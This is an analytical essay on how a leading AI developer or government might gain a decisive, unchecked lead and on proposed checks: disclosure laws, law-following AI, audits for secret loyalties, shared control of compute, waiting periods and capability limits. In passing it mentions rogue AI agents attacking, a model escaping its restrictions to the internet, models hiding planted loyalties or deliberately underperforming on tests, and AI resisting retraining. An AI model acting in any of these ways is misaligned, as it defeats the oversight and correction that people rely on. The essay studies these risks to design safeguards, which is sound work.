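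A legal advocacy group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under California's anti-hacking law, arguing that OpenAI is liable even if the agents acted on their own. California also sued on 16 November. The state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If a court accepts that reasoning, a developer could be liable for what its AI does even when nobody at the company intended it.

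There was no verdict by early December, and there may not be one for years. The suit has one advantage over the federal actions. California's officials don't work for the president, so a president who wanted to protect a developer couldn't order them to drop the case. But a lawsuit usually follows an injury, and a developer quietly building a decisive lead may injure nobody until it is too late to sue.

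### What developers must disclose about models they keep

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which protects some whistleblowers, is also one of the few laws that deal with internal deployment. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months, and the office can keep them confidential.

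The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, so a developer doesn't have to report a growing lead over competitors. It also doesn't need permission to use a model internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, equal to about 40 minutes of the revenue OpenAI expected in 2025. If AI progressed at ten times its November 2026 pace, each quarterly summary would cover as much progress as two and a half years at the November 2026 pace.

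New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and has similar requirements. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Developers must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a threshold of computing power, which could alert officials before the model is released. But these duties mostly apply to models on the European market. The act's preamble exempts a model that a company uses only internally, as long as the use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A model that only did AI research could probably be exempt. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act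 Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says the act defines a serious incident for AI systems but not for the models inside them, which leaves unclear what a model's developer has to report.

The American state laws may not last. An executive order of December 2025 sought to discourage state AI rules and asked for a federal law to override them (Morrison Foerster, 2025). A bipartisan draft bill would temporarily override some of them, the law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026. Duball found Congress deadlocked in September. A single national rule would be simpler for developers, but if it dropped the reports on internal use, officials would know less than they do now.

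### Four rehearsals for a crisis

RAND has tested how the US government might respond to an AI emergency in a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, Robot Insurgency. Participants played the president's senior national security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what was happening and recommend a course of action.

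Participants' recommendations depended on whom they blamed. The responses proposed by those who suspected China made no sense if terrorists or a rogue AI were responsible. Many thought the government couldn't cope with such an attack, and that responding well might be nearly impossible if rogue agents had already spread so widely. They wanted three things in place beforehand: a way to analyse AI and cyberattacks quickly, infrastructure that could withstand an attack, and a detailed plan.

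Four discussions of an invented crisis can't show how a real government would behave, and nobody in the scenario was trying to make a company dominant. But officials would face the same problem if a chief executive used AI agents to carry out an attack and blamed a malfunction. If they believed that explanation, they would ask the company for help, and the people best able to identify the attacker might be the executive's own employees.

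### One national project or several

Some people want to reduce these dangers by merging the leading American developers into one national project. They argue that competition at home makes developers careless. Merging four American developers would still leave a Chinese one, so there would be two rivals instead of five. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, that change lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 50% if the rivals are bitter and nobody knows how capable anyone is. The merger might lower the risk further, since the new project would combine its members' chips and researchers and so probably have a larger lead.

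A larger lead helps only if the project's leaders use it to improve safety. If merging increased their lead over China from three months to nine, they could pause for six months and still be ahead. But they might instead use the extra months to get further ahead, as the players of Intelligence Rising did when they refused every offer to wait. China's government could also respond by racing harder. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson raised this possibility in their 2024 Forethought essay, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* They were unsure whether a merger would ease the race overall or keep secrets safer, but were more confident that it would concentrate power, and they tentatively opposed a merger.

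Competitors can limit abuse by hiring away the leader's unhappy staff, selling to customers it has cut off, and lending inspectors a comparable AI to search its models for secret loyalties. A national project, by contrast, would have to inspect itself. Competitors' staff can also speak up for a rival company, as OpenAI and Google employees did when they filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon.

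In the same dispute, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. A government that needs only one willing supplier can choose the most compliant one, so having several developers may make government abuse easier.

Suppose a president wants to use AI to seize power, and each developer has an independent 20% chance of agreeing to help. With one national project, the chance of getting help is 20%. With three developers, it is 49% if any one of them is enough, but 0.8% if the president needs all three. One developer is probably enough to run mass surveillance, but may not be enough for a coup, because the other two could expose it or help its opponents. The chances aren't really independent, since a president could threaten all three developers at once, but threatening all three still seems harder than replacing the head of a single project.

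Merging developers under the state would also give the capability to whoever controls the army and the police. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how the first project to build AGI might unintentionally become a world government. Its board would decide what the AI should obey. If an intelligence explosion then gave the project a decisive strategic advantage, the board could decide whether anyone else got any power. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to reach that position, because its own government could watch it and take it over, but a government has no authority above it that could do the same.

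The essay nevertheless concludes that the prospect of a world government is a reason to prefer a project led by governments, because companies have never had to govern political power and an AI that answers to a chief executive probably leads to autocracy. This makes sense if the project will become a world government whoever runs it, but it may not if who runs it also affects whether it becomes one. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of becoming a world government and would then turn autocratic 90% of the time, while a state project has a 20% chance and would do so 40% of the time. Then the overall risk of autocracy is 4.5% for the company and 8% for the state project. Forethought presents its ideas as considerations to weigh against others.

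To reduce the risk from a state project, Forethought suggests a coalition of democracies, so that if one government turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it. It argues against including every country, partly because the United States would probably refuse. Also, in a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, because a country that could create digital citizens might otherwise outvote the rest. Countries outside the coalition would get large benefits and assurances that the project wouldn't violate their sovereignty.

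The arrangement would also be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years. Forethought's precedent is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, in which the United States accepted less control despite being the technological leader. When Intelsat began in 1964, interim rules gave the United States 61% of the votes. Permanent rules that took effect in 1973 capped any member's share at 40%. But the United States needed other countries to build ground stations and buy satellite services, whereas members of an AI coalition might have nothing left to bargain with by the time they renegotiated.

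China has several competing developers, but they answer to a state that no independent court restrains. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the United States has no stable balance between companies and the state, while in China the Communist Party is clearly in command. In November 2020, for example, Chinese regulators halted the share sale of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have been the largest ever, and Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised the regulators in a speech less than two weeks earlier.

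A Chinese chief executive is therefore less likely than an American one to overpower the state. The Party, however, could take over any lead that a Chinese developer gained. It could also merge the developers at any time, so competition between them offers little protection against it. The models they have already published offer a bit more, because the Party can forbid new releases but can't recall the copies that people abroad have downloaded. In May 2025 China had about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States about 75%, by Segal's figures, so a decisive Chinese lead would probably require better software or stolen models.

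## Checks set up before anyone has a decisive lead

People accept limits on power more readily when they don't know who will end up holding it. A developer that is sure to win has little to gain from any agreement, so anyone who wants its consent should ask before anyone has a decisive lead.

Suppose, as an illustration, that three developers are racing for a prize and the winner will keep all of it. Their chances of winning are 50%, 30% and 20%. They could agree now to divide the prize equally, whoever wins. Each values a share $s$ of the prize at $\sqrt{s}$, so the first third is worth more to it than the other two thirds combined. An equal split is then worth

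$$\sqrt{1/3}\approx 0.58$$

to each of them, while racing is worth 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. All three prefer the split. Once one developer's chance of winning passes 58%, it refuses.

The others could still offer the leader more than a third. A developer with a chance $p$ of winning will accept any share above $p^2$, but that minimum rises quickly as the developer pulls ahead.

| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share it accepts if value is the square root of the share | Smallest share it accepts if value is proportional to the share |
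|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 58% | 33% | 58% |
| 80% | 64% | 80% |
| 95% | 90% | 95% |

If value is proportional to the share, an equal split is worth only 0.33 to each developer, and the leader refuses it from the start. The leader wants at least half of the prize and the others want at least 30% and 20%, so nobody gains from a deal. But if racing has a 10% chance of destroying the prize, the developers' chances of winning fall to 45%, 27% and 18%, which leaves 10% of the prize for them to bargain over.

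Which version is more realistic depends on what a company's leaders want. If they want to be rich, they should be keen to settle for a safe share, since a second trillion dollars would be of little use to them. They may be less willing to settle if they want to decide humanity's future, because the last tenth of control may matter as much to them as the first.

*AI-enabled coups* makes a similar argument without the numbers. While nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful leaders have reason to want protection against whoever it turns out to be. But the argument assumes more uncertainty than AI companies have, since they can see roughly who is ahead. The numerical example also explains only why companies might sign an agreement. The eventual winner would do better by breaking it, so the checks have to work even if the winner no longer wants to comply.

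### Three tests for a check

A check meant to restrain a developer with a decisive lead should bind the strongest party, since an agreement among everyone except the leader only helps the leader. Outsiders should be able to verify that the developer is complying. The check should also still work after the lead appears, when the developer may no longer need investors, staff or customers.

Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, now works at OpenAI on how free societies can adapt to AI. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), he borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for written rules that nobody has the power to enforce. He wants a balance in which no single actor or small group can dominate the rest, but without spreading power as thinly as possible, which could let any malicious individual do great harm.

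A check can be useful even if a determined leader could remove it. *AI-enabled coups* suggests that many people who might seize power would do so only if they happened to have an easy way. Removing a check also takes time and alarms other people, especially if the check is so small a burden that the leader has no good excuse for removing it.

The table lists the main proposals.

| Check | What it would prevent | Main cost | Who must agree |
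|---|---|---|---|
| Selling any model used internally | A company being the only user of the best AI | Dangerous abilities spread | Lawmakers |
| Equal AI for courts, legislatures and auditors | Officials being outmatched by the company they oversee | Computers, staff and more chances for theft | Developers, and whoever pays |
| Disclosure of internal deployment | A lead that nobody outside knows about | Competitors learn from it | Lawmakers, or developers voluntarily |
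| AI that obeys the law | Leaders replacing people who would refuse illegal orders | Mistaken refusals, and disputes about the law | Developers, and governments as customers |
| Audits for secret loyalties | AI that covertly serves one person | Auditors see trade secrets | Developers |
| Shared control of computers | One person starting or diverting a huge project | Delays and blocked research | Data centre owners, chipmakers and governments |
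| A joint international project | One government holding the lead alone | Slow decisions, and one very powerful project | Several governments |

### Giving others the same AI

Cotra suggests requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally. Competitors could then use the leader's best model in their own research, and the government could use it for defence. The rule is aimed at a company that stops selling its best model because using it for its own research has become more valuable than selling it.

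A company could obey such a rule and still keep nearly all the benefit. It could charge a price that nobody would pay, or sell 1% of its computing hours and use the rest for its own AI labour. Lawmakers would have to set a minimum share of hours that the company must sell and let buyers bid for them. Cotra acknowledges that they would also need inspectors who could find out which models the company was using.

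A more serious problem is that some models may be too dangerous to sell. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI already think this of their companies' unreleased models. The rule, if applied strictly, would force a company to stop using such a model, which might be the safest outcome. But companies would ask for an exemption on safety grounds and could then use it for every model they wanted to keep to themselves.

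*AI-enabled coups* proposes different rules for different AI abilities. Ideally, the public would have access to AI that is good at general intellectual work and strategy. If that is too risky, access should go to many people inside the company, its auditors, and the executive and legislative branches. Before releasing AI that is very good at hacking, developers should use it to secure AI companies, government systems and essential infrastructure, with several people watching. Nobody should use AI to develop weapons without substantial oversight, including from parts of the government that aren't involved in the project.

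Courts and legislatures may need the best AI even more than competitors do. If a company's lawyers have a model that can find every weakness in a statute, a judge with last year's model may not notice when they exploit one. Giving the best model only to the president's officials would strengthen the president against Congress, so each branch needs its own access. Each would also need models from several developers, since a model secretly built to serve someone else could mislead a judge as easily as a general.

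A single copy of a model wouldn't help public institutions for long. At ten times the November 2026 pace of progress, a three-month-old model would have about 1/320 of the newest model's time horizon. Public institutions would have to get each model when the company's own staff did. They would also have to run it on computers the company couldn't switch off, or they would lose it in the first serious dispute.

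Disclosure is a much less demanding check. The coup report recommends that developers reveal their models' abilities, the rules they train models to follow, and how they use their computing power. If a company moved most of its chips from serving customers to internal research, that would be a clear sign that it might soon gain a decisive lead. Outsiders could compare its reported computing use with records from the firms that rent it computers, though a company with its own data centres would be harder to check.

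But disclosure can't stop anyone who doesn't care what others know. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared METR's independent monitoring of his company to bank supervision. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The comparison is still useful, because a regulator that could impose heavy penalties but had no information would be just as weak.

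### AI that refuses to help

Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders, as the soldiers and staff it might replace can. Cotra would require developers to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls that stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training a model to do otherwise.

The law is a good standard because a company can't rewrite it alone, but it is incomplete. The coup report notes that inserting a secret loyalty might be legal, and that help with a power grab can look like help with ordinary lobbying. A ruler who controlled the legislature could also change the law. The report therefore proposes extra rules, such as requiring AI to refuse to help anyone bypass a developer's security or insert a secret loyalty into a model. Military AI should also take orders through several officials, so that no single person could direct enough of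 it to stage a coup.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how Claude should behave and why, and it goes further than the law. Claude must never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. In less extreme cases, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Anthropic compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed. The rules also apply to requests from Anthropic.

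This is a real commitment, because it could constrain the people who wrote it. But the constitution also tells Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, since training may have given it unnoticed flaws in its values. Claude may refuse to take part in something seriously wrong, but it shouldn't deceive the people overseeing it, sabotage their work or resist retraining. So a chief executive who controlled the training could respond to a refusal by training a more obedient model. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, so a specialised internal model might follow different rules from the start.

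It seems better to make sure that no one person can change what the AI will refuse than to have Claude fight back. Fighting back would be risky because an AI that resisted retraining whenever it judged its makers illegitimate would be a good check only if its judgement was sound, and could otherwise take over. *AI-enabled coups* recommends that developers avoid creating models without safeguards where they can, and otherwise require several people's permission to use such models and record what the models do. This is difficult because researchers retrain models all the time, and almost any retraining could weaken a model's rules.

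Mistaken refusals would create pressure to remove the rules. If AI does a billion tasks a day inside a company and wrongly refuses one in 100,000, that causes 10,000 interruptions a day, and engineers will soon ask for a version that doesn't refuse. A patient executive could also split a plan into hundreds of requests that each look harmless. The report's answer is to keep records and have people, helped by AI, look for patterns across many conversations. That works against a scheme that takes months, but it would be too late if the scheme only needed a military robot to obey one illegal order.

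### Looking for hidden loyalties

To find a secret loyalty, auditors need to see how the developer made the model. Marks and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving a model a hidden objective and asking teams of researchers to discover it. The teams that could examine the training data succeeded, and a team that could only ask the model questions failed. The coup report therefore recommends that outside auditors see the model's inner workings, its training data and, ideally, the code and the record of every change to it. If a company won't allow that, its own staff could do the deeper audit while outsiders did a shallower one, but the staff would then be checking for loyalty to the chief executive who employs them.

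Some precautions are simple. A developer can calculate a digital fingerprint of a finished model and store copies in several safe places. If anyone alters the model later, its fingerprint will no longer match the stored copies. Different teams can control different stages of training, and several people can review each piece of code. These measures protect against tampering by a few insiders, but not against a loyalty that was already in the model when the developer first calculated its fingerprint.

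Audits should start while people still do much of the development work, because a disloyal model could make its successors disloyal. If auditors have checked each model and how it built the next one, they can have some confidence in a model that is too capable for them to examine directly. An auditor who arrives after the company has gained a large lead would have to use much weaker tools to judge a superintelligence, without a trustworthy record of how it was built.

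### Control over the computers

A developer can't run a model without computers, so the people who control the computers can stop it from running, whether or not the model follows their instructions. Several parties could share that control. For example, a data centre might run a very large training project only with approval from two of three keyholders, such as the developer, the data centre's owner and a public agency.

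Suppose each keyholder has an independent 10% chance of approving a dangerous project and a 10% chance of blocking a legitimate one. If any two of three keyholders can approve a project, the chance of each mistake falls to 2.8%. Requiring all three to approve cuts the chance of approving a dangerous project to 0.1%, but raises the chance of blocking a legitimate one to 27%. Requiring two of three therefore makes both mistakes less likely than relying on one keyholder, provided that nobody can bribe or threaten two keyholders together.

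Shared control would constrain the strongest developer and could keep working after it took a decisive lead, as long as the developer couldn't make its own chips or break into the locks. A model with state-level hacking ability might be able to break into them quite soon, so the locks would need some physical part, such as a power switch in someone else's building. Outsiders could inspect that more easily than software. Companies would have to accept delays, and a keyholder might demand favours in return for approval.

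A joint international project could apply the same idea to governments. In the satellite organisation Intelsat, the United States accepted a smaller share of the votes partly because it needed other countries' cooperation. A similar AI project would do little to restrain its strongest member if all the computers were on that member's territory, since it could ignore a vote and keep the model. The members would have to spread the computers across countries or divide the keys. Like the three developers, they should agree on this before any of them becomes confident of succeeding alone.

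Governments were still far from such an arrangement in late 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed an agreement between the United States and China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help prevent a war over a misunderstanding, but neither country gave up any control over its own AI.

### Making each model wait

If AI progress were slower, a few months' lead would be worth less, and courts and legislatures would have more time to react. By late 2026 the leaders of the largest developers were proposing ways to slow progress, mainly out of fear of losing control of AI rather than concern about concentrated power.

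In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to slow down so that safety work could keep up. It proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies with employee-like access, having industry and democratic governments jointly govern the pace, and cooperating with China on safety while keeping the chip restrictions. In November, Amodei added an outline for a law. Amodei still opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, citing AI's great benefits and the need to keep authoritarian states from building it first.

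*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the main provisions. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to independent audits and allow evaluators on their premises. The government could block training or releases. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

That wait could have a large effect. Suppose again that AI progresses at ten times the November 2026 pace, so time horizons double every 11 days. Suppose also that each doubling requires a new model built with the previous one's help, and that research stops during the wait.

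| Wait before a new model can help build the next | Time per doubling | Ratio of time horizons with a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 days | 320 |
| 14 days | 25 days | 13 |
| 60 days | 71 days | 2.4 |
| 90 days | 101 days | 1.9 |

In this simple model, a 90-day wait makes a three-month lead worth barely more than it was in November 2026. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older AI models would continue research during the wait, and companies would try to make each new AI model a bigger improvement. If each one brought two doublings instead of one, a 60-day wait would leave the ratio at 4.7 instead of 2.4. Companies would also argue about what counts as a new model.

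A wait gives a company a strong reason to cheat. If one company waited 60 days each time and another secretly didn't, the second would gain about 14 extra doublings in six months under the same assumptions. Evaluators would therefore have to see every day what the company's AI was working on, and someone would have to be able to stop the work. Foreign competitors might not wait. An American company with a six-month lead over a Chinese one that ignored the rule could lose that lead after three waits.

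Anthropic has begun to impose a weaker version on itself. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that it will wait 14 days, which Amodei admitted was much shorter than the 60 he had called for. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This shows that a leading company will voluntarily give up some time while it has close competitors, but Anthropic could drop both measures at any time.

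The wait would limit concentrated power more if lawmakers combined it with the sale rule. A law could let public institutions, auditors and approved competitors use the model during the 60 days when the company couldn't use it for AI research.

### Limiting how capable AI becomes

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, instead of limiting AI's speed. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safeguards improved. According to Landymore, OpenAI had paused training in September after one of its models escaped its restrictions and reached the internet.

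A limit on AI capability can help prevent a decisive lead because the other companies can catch up while the leader is stopped at the same level. A waiting period lacks this advantage, since making every company wait 60 days leaves the leader just as many months ahead. Under a limit, the leader could still use the time to buy more chips and win customers, but once the others caught up, its AI would no longer be better than theirs.

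The level is hard to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests using perplexity. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Let $p$ be the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. The model's loss is the average of $-\ln p$, and its perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so a lower perplexity means better predictions.

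The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives some of OpenAI's figures, which come from tests on its own unpublished code. The loss was about 0.99 at the time of GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. This means the probability a model typically gave to the correct fragment rose from about 37% to 47%. The difference between a chatbot that made frequent mistakes and one that does original mathematics is quite small on this scale, so a limit would have to be precise.

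Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index Anthropic uses. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare the results. Worst of all, Kaplan thinks a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be a more dangerous way to make AI more capable.

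OpenAI's history supports the criticism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress in between. Mowshowitz still considers perplexity useful to track, as does Cotra, who now works at METR.

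Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. At ten times the November 2026 pace, halving the speed would reduce the advantage of a three-month lead from a factor of 320 to about 18. Ivanov isn't sure the estimate would hold, because companies under such a limit would put far more effort into other kinds of training.

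A better limit would combine several measures, including tests of the finished model and of how much AI research it can do, and outsiders would run the tests. OpenAI's essays don't name an outside verifier, according to the Rupture Brief, while Kaplan's post supports evaluators inside companies. Even good tests could fail if a model deliberately did badly on them, or if its developer trained it to do so to hide that it had exceeded the limit.

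### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, accused Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the rules or the regulator to serve its own interests. VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks's argument that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a big company with one family of models can absorb, but that make no sense for the many small custom models that businesses use.

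Rules that apply to every developer could favor the largest, which can more easily afford to comply. If compliance cost $50 million a year, that would be about 0.4% of the $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected in 2025, but more than the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting developers that spend less than, say, $1 billion a year on training. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, particularly those that people can download and strip of safeguards. But a small model can't give its developer a decisive lead, so rules meant to prevent such a lead needn't cover it.

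Anthropic could also gain from slower progress in ways that an exemption wouldn't affect. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs a few companies to keep their hold on the market unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the calls to slow down may be sincere but thinks the extra time would be strategically useful to the leading developers. If everyone slowed down equally, the leader would stay in front and its current model would earn money for longer.

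Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and has supported regulation despite earlier accusations of regulatory capture. Karpf thinks Amodei is right about the danger of a commercial race but can't separate his moral concerns from his financial interests. He points out that Amodei wasn't concerned enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Karpf calls for stronger rules that companies don't write, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's conclusion.

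Sacks's charge of regulatory capture seems a fair warning about the details of the rules, but a weak reason to have none. A wait would do most to slow the company whose AI does the largest share of its research, which is also the company most likely to gain a decisive lead. Capture is more likely in provisions such as who chooses the evaluators and how much a newcomer must spend before the rules apply. The power to block training deserves more suspicion than Sacks's argument suggests, because a president could use it to favour an obedient company. A law could require a court to confirm within days any order to block training.

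Congress would have to pass any such law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that American legislation had largely stalled. Stanton also reports that Democrats would take control of both chambers in January 2027 and that their leaders want a bill on AI. Trump might oppose such a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

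### A developer six months ahead

Suppose Congress passes a law, and two years later an imaginary company called Northgate has a six-month lead, with AI progressing at ten times the November 2026 pace. The law requires a 60-day wait, evaluators inside the company, audits for secret loyalties and outside approval for any change to what the AI refuses to do. During each wait, Northgate must give the model to public institutions and approved competitors. With the wait, Northgate's AI could do tasks about six times as long as its nearest rival's could, rather than about 100,000 times as long.

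Northgate's chief executive first tries to keep a new model secret but fails because the evaluators work in the building and can see what the computers are running. The executive then asks the model for a plan to weaken the law through lobbying, donations and friendly experts. The plan is legal, so the model helps. No check prevents this, but the company's opponents can ask the same model how to respond.

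Next, the executive wants a copy of Northgate's AI that obeys every order. An engineer could make one in an afternoon, but Northgate's computers can't run it without approval from an outside keyholder, who refuses. So the executive expels the evaluators and tells the engineers to break the lock. If Northgate rents its computers, their owner can switch them off within hours; otherwise, the police can cut the power, provided the police don't depend on Northgate's AI. Either response works only if somebody decides quickly, and a 60-day wait gives them more time than an 11-day doubling would.

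The law is weakest if the president supports the executive. The federal agency that holds the second key would approve the obedient copy, the police would stay away, and a lawsuit would take years. Soldiers and state officials might still resist, and they would have a much better chance with AI nearly as good as Northgate's. They would have it only if the access rule had given the courts, Congress and the states copies to run on their own computers, because Northgate could cut off access over the internet that day. But each copy would be one more that a foreign spy could steal.
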